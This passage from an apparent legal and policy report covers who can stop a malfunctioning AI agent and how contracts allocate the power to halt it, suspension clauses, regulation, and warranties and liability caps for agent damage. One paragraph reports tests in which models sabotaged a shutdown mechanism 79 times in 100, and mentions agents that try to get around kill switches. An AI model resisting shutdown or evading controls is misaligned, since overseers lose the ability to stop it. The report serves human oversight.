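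The retailer therefore needs protection in place before the agent sends the command. An approval gate puts detection and the decision before the action, so a refused command leaves nothing to undo. The gate has to cover the right actions. Anthropic's list of prohibitions omitted form submissions, but a rule requiring approval for anything sent to an outside party would have covered the tip.

Delayed deletion makes a deletion reversible for a limited time. The host marks the data as deleted but keeps it for a set period, as Railway now does for 48 hours. This works if staff can detect the deletion, decide what to do and cancel it within that period. If an agent deletes the archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday and staff notice at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed, which is too late for a 48-hour delay. Staff would notice the loss of a live database within minutes, but nobody may open an archive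 for months, so the archive needs a longer delay even though the live database is worth more. The agent's credential must also not allow it to shorten the delay or permanently delete the data early.

A separate backup that the agent can't reach helps after the delay has run out, and also when an agent corrupts data without deleting it. The retailer then loses only what has changed since the last backup, up to a day's work if it makes one every night. But if it keeps backups for 30 days and discovers corruption after 72 days, every remaining copy contains the corruption.

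A backup cannot undo a sent message. The agent's software can hold an outgoing message for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it, but once it is sent, the retailer can only apologise and correct it. Quick detection still has some value, because a correction on 19 July would have been more useful to the Philadelphia police than one in October.

### Survey evidence on readiness

Many people who would have to respond to an incident don't know how fast their firm could stop an AI system. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people working in audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. Asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% said they did not know, 32% said within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process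 for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly.

These answers suggest that much of the confidence is untested. Even if all of the 12% with a regularly tested process were among the 32% who said they could halt a system within an hour, 20% of respondents gave that time without such a process. An hour is also a generous limit, since the merging agent would make 1,200 changes in that time.

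ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* covers 681 European respondents, of whom 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could do so and 21% said within half an hour. ISACA takes this to suggest that at most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour. That goes further than the data, because the poll measures what individuals know. A privacy officer may not know a halt time that the operations team has tested, and some of those who did not know may work at firms that can stop a system in a minute. The poll also asked about AI systems in general, not just agents, and many of those systems only answer questions. ISACA sells training and credentials in AI governance, so it has an interest in reporting a gap.

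The evidence about banks is weaker than the *American Banker* headline implies. Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance products to banks, asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Of those surveyed, 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline's claim that 72% of banks "lack" these things comes from adding the two figures together.

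But the survey asked respondents to pick their bank's weakest area in handling AI risk, so the 34% shows only that about a third of these bankers see kill-switch protocols as that area. A bank's weakest area may still be adequate. A banker whose employer has a working kill switch could choose it because everything else is better, and one whose employer has none could choose regulatory reporting as the more pressing gap. The survey therefore gives no estimate of how many banks lack a kill switch. American Banker also writes that over a third of bankers cannot say with confidence that they have one, which doesn't follow from the 34% either.

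Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) is a survey about AI agents specifically. Token Security commissioned it and benefits from alarming results, because it sells tools for managing the credentials of software and AI agents. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that 418 IT and security professionals responded in January 2026. When an agent exceeds its defined scope, 38% require a person's approval, 24% log the action, and 11% block it automatically.

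Only the automatic block is certain to stop an agent when nobody is paying attention. Approval also works if the agent has to wait for it, while a log entry only helps someone detect the action later. In the same survey, 66% said they had clear guardrails defining what their agents may do, but only 11% block automatically, so many of these guardrails probably depend on a person stepping in.

Staff cannot revoke the credentials of an agent they don't know exists. A Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 82% of organisations had discovered unknown agents in the past year, although 68% reported high confidence in their visibility. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so old credentials may remain valid long after an agent's work has finished.

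Monitoring was also mostly periodic (59%). If a firm reviews its agents' activity once a week, a fault that begins at a random moment goes unnoticed for an average of three and a half days. In that time, the merging agent would make about 100,000 changes if it ran day and night at 20 changes a minute.

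## Who must guarantee that an agent can be stopped

A firm may know how quickly an agent can be stopped but not which company must stop it. Suppose an outsourced IT provider runs an agent that installs software updates for forty clients, and the agent starts installing a faulty update at a chain of dental clinics with 300 computers. The clinics could cut off the agent's access, the IT provider could end its program, the cloud host could suspend the account, and the model provider could refuse the agent's requests. If these companies haven't agreed who must act, each may wait for another to do it.

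### Power, right and duty

A company has the power to stop an agent if its staff are technically able to, the right if stopping it would not breach a contract or the law, and the duty if failing to stop it would. The power, the right and the duty often belong to different companies. The clinics have the power because they issued the agent's credentials and can revoke them, but they may lack the right if they promised the IT provider uninterrupted access. The model provider also has the power, and its terms with the IT provider probably give it the right, but it owes the clinics no contractual duty because it has no contract with them.

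If the parties have negotiated nothing special, the usual position is roughly this:

| Company | Power | Right | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client, client-run | Can end the program and revoke its credentials | Yes, as deployer | Falls on the client first, as deployer |
| Client, service-run | Can revoke the credentials but not end the program | Unclear unless the contract grants it | Little by contract; the law may add one |
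| Supplier, client-run | Can disable the agent if it runs on the supplier's servers | Under its terms of service | Usually none unless the contract adds one |
| Supplier, service-run | Can end the program for one client or for all | Yes, as deployer | Falls on the supplier first, but often with no time limit |
| Model provider, both | Can refuse requests from an account | Under its terms with the account holder | Seldom any to the client |
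| Host, both | Can refuse credentials and cancel jobs it has accepted | Under its terms with the client | To honour a revocation, but seldom to watch for faults |

The client in the service-run arrangement has the weakest position. The clinics stand to lose the most, but on their own they can only revoke access, and they may not be sure the contract lets them.

Casper and Mindermann propose that the agent's developer build the means of stopping it and that the deployer decide what triggers a stop. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent acts would reverse the effects of its actions. That may be the deployer, the platform or both, so the contract still has to name one party responsible for the reversal.

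The power to intervene helps the client little unless someone has to use it within a set time. If PocketOS had had an emergency contact at Railway with an agreed response time, it could have avoided most of its two-day wait for its data.

### What a suspension clause has to say

Bristows suggests that customers may need a clear right to suspend or disable an agent quickly. The firm adds that the contract should settle how fast a suspension takes effect and what help the supplier gives during an incident. For the clinics, the clause could read:

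> (1) The Client may suspend the Agent at any time, without giving a reason, by calling the Supplier's emergency line or by revoking the Agent's credentials. (2) Within five minutes of a call, the Supplier will end the Agent's program and everything the Agent has started on the Supplier's systems. (3) Within thirty minutes, the Supplier will send the Client a list of unfinished jobs. An engineer with authority to change the Agent will then help until the Client's systems are in a safe state. (4) The Supplier will restart the Agent only with the Client's written consent.

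The words "without giving a reason" matter because a client that must give a reason can end up arguing about it while the agent keeps running. Paragraph 1 also makes revocation an agreed way to suspend the agent, so the clinics can use it without breaching a promise of access.

The five minutes start with a phone call, because both companies will have a record of it, and end when the program ends, which the supplier can prove from its logs. A promise to suspend the agent "promptly" would be open to interpretation in court and would not give the night shift a specific deadline. National Law Review recommends that service levels include incident response times, but these usually measure how soon somebody answers, so a supplier could meet its target by answering in two minutes even if it took two hours to stop the agent.

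The right limit depends on how fast the agent works. If this one updates six computers a minute, it will update another 30 in the five minutes after the call. With a limit of one hour, it would have time to update all 300. The parties should revisit the limit whenever the supplier makes the agent faster or lets it run more copies of itself.

Paragraph 2 applies only to the supplier's own systems, because the supplier can't promise what the host will do with jobs it has already accepted. The list in paragraph 3 includes those jobs, so the clinics know what to ask the host to cancel. Paragraph 4 is meant to keep the supplier from restarting the agent to meet its service targets before anyone knows what went wrong.

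National Law Review also recommends step-in rights, which would let a client take specified actions itself, but only when the supplier keeps failing. That limit makes sense for a help desk that is always slow, but an agent can cause the most damage in the first incident, so the client's right to cut it off has to apply from the start.

### Who pays for a needless halt

The clinics will sometimes stop an agent that was working properly. Suppose a one-day halt costs them £2,000 in staff time and late updates, and a real fault, left alone, would cost £50,000. They should then halt the agent whenever the chance of a real fault is above 4%, since 4% of £50,000 is £2,000. Halting at that threshold is worthwhile even though up to 24 in 25 halts will be false alarms.

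A penalty for false alarms gives the clinics a reason to wait longer before halting the agent. If they owe the IT provider £3,000 for each needless halt, halting is worthwhile for them only when the chance of a fault is above about 9%. The IT provider would wait even longer if it made the decision. Suppose a halt costs it £2,000 in missed service targets, and it would have to pay only £10,000 of the damage from a real fault. It would then gain from halting only if the chance of a fault was above 20%.

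The client should therefore owe no damages for a halt it ordered in good faith. It is fair for the client to keep paying the ordinary fee while the agent is idle, which discourages it from using halts as a bargaining tool. The supplier should not have to meet its service targets during that time. If the investigation finds that the agent went beyond its permissions, the supplier should refund the fee and pay for returning the systems to a safe state. The warranties and the liability cap determine how much the supplier owes for the damage itself.

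A supplier that halts the agent should likewise owe nothing if it acted on evidence of danger, even if that evidence turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, the supplier has a reason to let an agent that is behaving suspiciously finish its work.

### How the US government buys the right to suspend

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the federal government, has put a right of suspension in its standard AI contract clause. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause covers purchases of agentic systems as well as chatbots and overrides conflicting terms of service. It took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA adopted it as a deviation from its regulations, and formal rulemaking is to follow.

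GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government suspend use "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the June draft kept that wording, but the final clause allows suspension "at any time". The older wording invited a dispute over whether a performance issue existed and when the contractor had fixed it, which an agency no longer has to win before suspending use.

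A right to "suspend use" is enough for a chatbot, which does nothing once people stop typing. An agent may have queued jobs and started sub-agents that can keep running, and the sentence sets no deadline for ending them. The first draft separately required contractors to provide a means of human "oversight, intervention, and traceability", but it set no time limit for intervening either. Its 72-hour deadline was for reporting incidents, with daily updates after that. An agency that buys an agent should add its own deadline, in minutes, for stopping the agent and everything it started.

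The clause also doesn't cover every agent that works for an agency. Will reports that it exempts AI that contractors use internally and that the government neither receives nor can access, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A service firm might argue that its agent is exempt even though the agent acts on the agency's accounts. The contracting officer can prevent this argument by naming the agent in the contract.

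The final clause limits what a contractor owes for decommissioning an AI system after a termination for cause to 25% of the affected order, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before such a termination. Private clients could copy the combination of immediate suspension and slower termination, which lets them stop the agent before settling who was at fault.

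GSA had more trouble deciding how far down the supply chain the duties should go. A "flow-down" term requires a contractor to put the same duty into its contracts with subcontractors. GSA's first draft made the contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, even one outside the contract. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that the June draft extended the duties through the whole supply chain, including to developers with no part in the main contract. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

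The objection is sound when applied to stopping an agent. A developer that has published a model's weights can't stop a copy running on someone else's servers, and it may have no contract with the company running it. Will quotes Nvidia's Bruce Andrews as arguing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final clause largely follows this principle, since it binds only subcontractors that handle government data. A company that runs a model for an agency's agent would normally handle such data, and it is also the company that can refuse the agent's requests.

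The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. If it promises an agency to stop the agent within five minutes and its own supplier promises only "reasonable efforts", the contractor is responsible when the stop takes longer. The IT provider is in the same position with its forty clients, so it should promise them only what it can do alone or what its own suppliers have promised it.

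### When the supplier stops the agent first

A supplier or model provider may also stop an agent that the client wants to keep running. It might suspect misuse, be owed money, or want to retire an old model. If the model provider mistakes the agent's work at one client for a cyberattack and suspends the IT provider's account, all forty clients lose the service. None of them has a contract with the model provider, and some may not know its name. The abrupt cut-off can also leave an update half installed.

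The order to stop can also come from elsewhere. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes GSA's first draft as following the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", in which federal agencies were ordered to stop using the company's technology. An office that relied on one of the company's models would have lost it even if the model had worked perfectly.

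GSA's first draft made it hard for a supplier to withdraw its service. It gave the government an irrevocable licence for the length of the contract and barred the AI from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the June draft kept the licence irrevocable but limited it to the work in the contract. A client that copies the first draft's stronger terms could deter its supplier from halting an agent that the supplier believes is malfunctioning.

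Contracts should treat safety and commercial reasons for stopping an agent separately. A supplier with evidence of serious harm should be free to halt the agent at once, but it should stop no more than it has to, tell the client immediately and hand over the list of unfinished jobs. In the example, the model provider would block the one suspicious client and leave the other 39 running. It can do this only if the IT provider gives each client's agent its own identifier. The supplier should have to give notice before stopping an agent because of an unpaid bill or a retired model.

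A client cannot know from notice alone whether a replacement model works. GSA's first draft asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to a successor model alongside the old one, for 30 days if it was a major version and 15 if it was minor. Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) recommends that private buyers borrow the structure of GSA's final clause, which includes notice of model changes, access to the successor and tests that the buyer runs itself. Zava had earlier argued for a right to export data and a "warm fallback", a substitute that is ready to take over. Bristows also recommends that the contract specify whether the client gets its workflow settings, decision logs and operating history in a usable format when it leaves.

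None of this helps during an unannounced cut-off unless the client has planned for one. Today's General Counsel's *Be Careful When Contracting Agentic AI to Mitigate Serious Risks* (2026) says that business continuity plans must account for kill-switch scenarios. Suppose the IT provider's agent also closes 600 support tickets a day across all its clients, and a technician can close 25. Replacing the agent would take 24 technicians. A provider with eight could close only 200 tickets a day, so it should agree with its clients beforehand whose tickets come first. Staff also lose skills they no longer use, and the latest version of IMDA's framework adds material on how this loss affects business continuity. A firm can guard against it by having people do some of the work by hand every month.

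An automatic fallback can undo a safety halt. If the model provider stops an agent that is installing a faulty update, and the IT provider's software switches to another company's model, the new model will carry on with the same instructions. The software should switch automatically only when a service has failed. If someone stopped the agent on purpose, a person should decide whether to resume.

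### What the law requires whatever the contract says

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for stopping a "high-risk" system, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who should get a loan, between two companies. The "provider" is the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name, usually the agent's supplier rather than the company behind the model. The "deployer" is the firm that uses the system under its own authority. A client that relies on a service firm's agent for its own hiring or lending may well count as a deployer too.

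Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Casper and Mindermann quote the requirement that a person be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button". The same provision requires the system to halt in a safe state, so a button that only kills the program may not be enough.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay. Under Article 20, a provider that finds its system in breach of the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act can therefore oblige a client to stop its own agent or a supplier to end the client's access.

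None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include hiring and credit, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products as a safety component, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

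Even then, the duties will not cover most business agents. An agent that installs updates, pays refunds or writes software is not normally high-risk, and the deployer's duty to suspend use concerns danger to people, not the loss of a client's data. Where the duties apply, the contract can't remove them. If a contract charges the client for every suspension, the client would have to pay even when the Act requires one, so the parties should exempt those suspensions from the charge.

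The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, keeps banks and other financial firms fully responsible for meeting their legal obligations when they use outside technology suppliers. The contract must include termination rights and require the supplier to help when a technology incident affects the service, either free or at a price set in advance. If the service supports critical or important functions, the contract must also require the supplier to keep it running during a transition period.

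These rules protect a bank better against a sudden cut-off of service than against a runaway agent. Using a termination right may take weeks, and the Act sets no deadline for stopping software. The 2023 guidance from US regulators on banks' third-party relationships also leaves responsibility with the bank, but it doesn't have the force of a regulation. In both jurisdictions, a bank that wants to be able to stop an agent within five minutes has to negotiate that term.

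### What voluntary texts add

IMDA's framework is written mainly for deployers, who it says remain accountable for what their agents do. It advises them to set out each outside company's duties in the contract. If the contract leaves gaps, the deployer should ask whether it can still tolerate the risk. If the supplier's security controls are inadequate, the deployer should build its own, find an alternative or give the agent less to do. This advice is useful to a small client that has to accept a supplier's standard terms. If the supplier won't promise to stop the agent within five minutes, the client can refuse to connect the agent to anything it could ruin in that time.

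IMDA also recommends denying an agent's actions by default when the approval system fails or the human supervisor is unreachable. In the Friday evening example, an agent that needed approval for each batch of updates would have installed nothing if nobody had answered, without any company having to notice the fault or order a stop.

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has published a profile that adapts a US government AI risk-management framework to agents. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, the profile recommends an automatic shutdown when an agent crosses set thresholds, a manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards that keep the agent from getting around either. It also cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100.

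The Stanford article criticizes the profile for treating the agent as a single thing to switch off, when it may have sub-agents: "killing the parent does not recall the children." This is a good reason for the sample clause to cover everything the agent has started. But the clause binds only the IT provider, so if a sub-agent runs on another company's servers, the provider needs a matching promise from that company.

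The article also argues that the profile doesn't explain how a shutdown mechanism would keep working against an agent that tries to get around it. This matters most for controls that the agent can reach. The article promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls as the remedy. Some of these, such as limits on how much an agent may do or spend, would reduce the damage even if a shutdown failed.

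Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct that requires its own models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model that reliably accepted shutdown would make other parties' controls more dependable, but someone would still have to order the shutdown.

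### Who should hold the final stop

One view is that the client must have the final power to stop the agent. The client suffers most of the damage, so it has the strongest reason to act on a small suspicion. It can also revoke the agent's access without asking anyone. The supplier may be unavailable overnight, insolvent or in dispute with the client, and its own mistake may have caused the fault.

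The opposing view is that only the supplier can stop an agent safely. It knows which jobs are half done, which sub-agents are running and in what order to end them. A client that simply cuts access may leave its own systems in a worse state. The supplier can also see patterns across clients. If the faulty update has reached five of the forty clients, only the IT provider can notice this and protect the other 35.

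Each view is right about part of the job, because no company can guarantee every step alone:

| Step | Who can guarantee it | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Block new actions on the client's systems | Client, through the host | The agent has its own credential and can reach no other, and the host refuses a revoked credential at once |
| End the agent's program and sub-agents | Whoever runs the agent's software: the service firm, or the client if it runs the agent on its own machines | A complete list of what the agent has started |
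| Cut the agent off from its model | Model provider | It can tell this agent's requests from others; scripts already running will continue |
| Cancel jobs already accepted | Host | The jobs are still waiting and the host offers a way to cancel them |
| Reach a safe state | Supplier and client together | The list of unfinished jobs, and staff who know the client's business |
| Restore data | Host or client, whichever holds the copies | Copies that the agent could not reach |

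The table also shows the limits of what a client can achieve by running the agent itself. If the agent is an online service, its program runs on the supplier's or host's computers, and the client can't stop it directly. Microsoft, for example, says it manages the computing infrastructure and application hosting in its platform and software services. A client of such a service controls the agent's credentials and settings but depends on the host for the rest.

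The client should therefore be able to block the agent's access without anyone's permission, and the supplier should have a duty to do everything that follows. The clinics should revoke access immediately and then call the IT provider. This may leave six computers half-updated, but waiting five minutes for the provider to stop the agent in an orderly way would let the faulty update reach another 30.

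For some tasks, the supplier should stop the agent before the client cuts its access. If an agent is moving the clinics' patient records from one server to another and deleting the old copies as it goes, a sudden loss of access could leave neither server with a complete set. Letting the agent work under supervision for a few more minutes might be safer. The parties can mark such tasks in the permission schedule and state how long the client will wait for an orderly stop before it cuts access anyway.

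## Warranties, indemnities and liability caps

If nobody stops an agent before it does damage, the contract largely decides who pays. Suppose a wholesaler pays a service firm $120,000 a year to run an agent that maintains its order database. The agent deletes the live database, and the wholesaler loses $600,000. How much it can recover depends on three contract terms. A warranty is a promise that something is or will be true, and breaking it gives the other party a claim. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from stated events. A liability cap is the most that a party can owe under the contract.

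### How the three devices fit together

To claim under a warranty, the wholesaler must prove that the service firm broke its promise and that the breach caused the loss. If the firm warranted that the agent would never delete anything, the database log is enough to prove the breach. If it warranted only that the service would match its documentation, the wholesaler must find a passage that the deletion contradicts, and there may be none. This is one reason to warrant the agent's behaviour instead.

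Under an indemnity, the wholesaler has to show only that the stated event happened and what it cost. If the firm had agreed to cover "any deletion the agent makes without approval", it would owe the money even if it had been careful. But technology suppliers usually indemnify clients only against claims by outsiders, especially claims of copyright or patent infringement, and such an indemnity doesn't cover a client's loss of its own data.

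The cap comes into play last. Once there is a breach or an indemnified event, the calculation is short:

> payment = the smaller of (the losses that count) and (the cap)

A client that negotiates only the liability cap may gain nothing, because the contract may allow recovery of so few losses that the total never reaches the cap. Many contracts also exclude indemnities from the cap, so liability under them has no upper limit.

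### "As is" terms and indirect loss

Sales law often adds unwritten promises to a contract, such as that a product is fit for its ordinary purpose. A supplier that provides its service "as is" removes these promises. If the supplier has made no written promise either, the wholesaler has no warranty to rely on when the agent deletes the database.

*Beyond the Sandbox* (2026), a guide from the insurance broker EPIC, suggests countering an "as is" clause with service levels tied to measurable performance. These are statistical targets, so a single disastrous deletion might not breach them. The client therefore also needs a promise that the agent will not take forbidden actions.

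Suppliers also exclude indirect loss, which depends on the claimant's particular circumstances, unlike direct loss, which follows naturally from a breach. The distinction goes back to *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, in which a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering the mill's broken crankshaft to the maker of the replacement. The court refused the miller his lost profits because the carrier had not known that the mill could not run without the shaft.

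Much of the damage from an agent's mistake can fall among the indirect losses that a contract excludes. After the PocketOS deletion, the car-rental firms couldn't find their bookings, and a supplier would probably call any business they lost as a result an indirect loss. The cost of rebuilding deleted data is harder to classify. It looks direct because it follows naturally from the deletion, but some suppliers list lost data among the losses they exclude. A client can avoid the argument by naming in the contract each kind of loss it wants to recover.

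### What the leading model providers promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, business customers get the service "as is", with no promise that it is accurate or error-free. OpenAI promised slightly more in its May 2025 services agreement, which warrants that the services will materially match their documentation.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
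| Promise about performance | None | Services will materially match the documentation |
| Indirect loss | No recovery; the list includes lost profits, revenue and data | No recovery, including for lost profits, unless an exception applies, such as gross negligence or a breach of OpenAI's security measures |
| Cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the previous 12 months |
| Outside the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the customer's fees |
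| Indemnity for the customer | Outsiders' intellectual property claims | Outsiders' intellectual property claims |

OpenAI has since replaced that agreement with one that took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary on a site that tracks such documents, still lists the most a customer can recover as what it paid in the past twelve months.

Neither indemnity would help a client whose agent deleted its database. Anthropic's also excludes claims arising from combining its services with other companies' technology, and an agent on a business system always combines the two.

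The liability caps apply to both sides, but the business's uncapped indemnity is broader than OpenAI's. Under the May 2025 agreement, a business that builds an application on OpenAI's models must cover OpenAI, without limit, for third-party claims related to that application. If the application is an agent and it malfunctions, OpenAI's liability to the business is normally capped at twelve months' payments.

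OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make the customer responsible for the actions its agents take and the purchases they make. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give them, and must set appropriate limits and review what they do. Beta features come "as-is" and without any indemnity, so a client should check whether an agent feature is labelled beta before connecting it to anything important.

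Anthropic also accepts no liability for losses when it suspends a customer's service for a reason its terms allow, such as a reasonable belief that the customer is breaking Anthropic's usage rules. If a model provider with similar terms mistook the IT provider's agent for a cyberattack and cut off service to all forty clients, the IT provider could probably recover nothing for the interruption.

### Treude's study of coding tools

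These terms come from two companies, but public terms for coding tools follow much the same pattern. For *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026), two researchers independently read 14 policy documents as they appeared online on 12 February 2026. The documents cover nine tools: OpenAI's ChatGPT and API, GitHub Copilot, Claude, AWS CodeWhisperer, JetBrains AI Assistant, Cursor, Replit, Sourcegraph Cody and Google's Gemini tools.

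The researchers sorted the clauses under four headings: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and automated or delegated use. They then compared how each provider combined its clauses, and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

Providers typically give users the rights to whatever the tool produces and make them responsible for it. OpenAI requires users to evaluate its output for accuracy, Replit accepts no liability for the accuracy of content, and GitHub makes users responsible for ensuring that Copilot's suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Some providers also require users to indemnify them. Replit's indemnity covers any loss the company suffers from their use of its platform. Cursor's is narrower and covers claims from unauthorised use, legal violations and content the user submits.

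The most important finding for agents is that the documents treat delegating work to an agent as ordinary use. A programmer who asks for one line of code and checks it has the same responsibility as one who leaves an agent to reorganise a whole project overnight. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, users rely at their own risk on "Actions", which include manipulating software and interacting with other systems. Treude thinks this allocation suits a tool that makes suggestions, but fits less well as agents carry out many steps with little supervision. The providers assume that users can check the work, which gets harder as the agent does more of it.

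Some protection also depends on the user's settings. OpenAI's indemnity for infringing output does not apply if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use relevant citation, filtering or safety features, and OpenAI kept this condition in its November update. The condition affects only intellectual property claims. The indemnity does not cover a deleted database, whether or not the client switched off approvals. But if a client negotiates a wider indemnity, the supplier may well attach a similar condition to it. The client would then need to know which settings its own programmers had changed.

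Treude also found that users rarely see these obligations in the product itself. A developer may see them only once, when creating an account.

The study can't show what large clients agree to, because it used public standard terms, several of them written for consumers or general users. For Anthropic, it used the consumer terms, whose cap ConductAtlas quotes as the greater of $100 and the last six months' payments. The cap for businesses under the commercial terms is twelve months' fees. For Google, the study included the general terms of service, and for AWS, only a service level agreement from 2023. Large clients negotiate their terms. Customers can also pay for enterprise options with higher caps, according to *Contracting around AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The study did not examine how courts apply the clauses or what suppliers pay when something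 goes wrong.

Even so, the providers' commercial terms suggest that the main finding extends to businesses that accept the standard contract. These businesses get a higher liability cap than consumers but are still responsible for what the agent does.

### How common caps are

lawandkoffee, in *The Contract You Signed Before Your AI Agent Existed*, states that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability at the customer's monthly subscription fee. For the wholesaler, that would mean a maximum of $10,000. The figure appears to come from Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, who reports only that 88% of AI vendors impose some cap. Mack gives no figure for caps at a monthly fee.

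Mack used data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, to compare AI vendors with suppliers of online software in general:

| Contract term | AI vendors | Online software in general |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the supplier's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |

The difference of seven percentage points in supplier caps may be due to chance. Mack describes the AI contracts as a sampling and does not say how many there were. If there were 50, a gap that size could easily arise by chance. The gap in warranties is much larger and probably matters more to a client, because a cap is irrelevant if the supplier has not promised anything it could be liable for breaking.

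TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why* reports that most contracts for online software cap liability at twelve months' fees. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms set the same cap. The law firm Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* gives the example of a client that pays $100,000 a year and so can recover at most $100,000. Honigman adds that most AI agreements also apply the cap to indemnities, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms do not.

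None of these figures shows what clients get when they negotiate contracts for an AI agent. For software contracts in general, Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) drew on 289 negotiated agreements, 880 suppliers' forms and 117 customers' forms, and treated the negotiated agreements as the best evidence of market practice. TermScout doesn't yet score AI clauses because the benchmarks for them are still developing. EPIC reports that separate, higher caps for privacy breaches and regulatory fines are becoming normal in enterprise AI contracts, but it gives no numbers.

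### The buyers' model agreement

In July 2026 the Intellectual Property Owners Association, whose members include large companies, published the model terms by Bridge and colleagues. On most points, the terms give an opening position and weaker fallbacks in case the supplier refuses it.

| Loss | Opening position | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Client's own losses from using outputs | Client bears them, except to the extent that the supplier's breach caused them | Client bears them, and the supplier is not responsible for the client's reliance on outputs |
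| Outsiders' claims about the client's inputs or its customers' use of outputs | Client indemnifies the supplier, except to the extent that the supplier's breach caused the loss | Client indemnifies the supplier for all claims from its use, absent the supplier's fraud or gross negligence |
| Outsiders' claims that the AI or its outputs infringe their rights | Supplier indemnifies the client, outside the general cap | If the client has to accept a cap, it should be much higher than the general one |

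Although the document is written for the client's side, its opening position concedes a good deal to the supplier. The client bears the consequences of using the AI unless the supplier has broken a promise, so the client's protection depends on the warranties and service levels elsewhere in the contract. The fallback is much worse for the client because, as Bridge and colleagues warn, it arguably frees the supplier from liability even when the supplier has broken an express warranty.

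They also advise against making service credits the client's only remedy. In their sample schedule, the largest credit for an outage is half the monthly fee. For the wholesaler, that would be $5,000, compared with a loss of $600,000.

The model terms leave the general liability cap to the wider agreement, so a client that adopts them still has to negotiate the figure that would limit most of its claims.

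They also do not deal clearly with an agent's actions. Bridge and colleagues define outputs as content, data, predictions, recommendations, classifications or "other results" that the model generates. A deletion command might count as one of these results. If it does, the supplier can argue that the client is responsible because executing the command was a use of the output. If it does not, the promise that outputs will be accurate does not cover the command.

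The client might do better under the security terms, which require the supplier to maintain safeguards reasonably designed to prevent unauthorised alteration or destruction of the client's data. The wholesaler could argue that a deletion outside the permission schedule was unauthorised, even though the agent used a valid credential. But the supplier could answer that its safeguards were reasonably designed, even though they failed.

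OpenAI's service terms and Anthropic's consumer terms both mention agents' actions explicitly, and both make the user responsible for them. A buyer should be equally explicit. In the wholesaler's contract, the clause could read:

> (1) "Action" means any command, payment, message or change that the Agent makes on a system or causes another system to make. (2) The Supplier will pay the Client's losses from any Action outside the Schedule, whether or not the Supplier was at fault. (3) Those losses include lost profit and the cost of emergency staff, restoring data and compensating the Client's customers.

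Paragraph 2 indemnifies the client for its own losses, so the wholesaler would not have to prove carelessness. The supplier will reasonably want an exception for losses the client caused, for instance by giving the agent a more powerful credential than agreed. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) divides responsibility for AI-written code similarly. The supplier is responsible for vulnerabilities in the code as delivered and tested, and the client bears the risk if it changes the code without rechecking it or runs it in an untested environment.

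### Dividing a $600,000 loss

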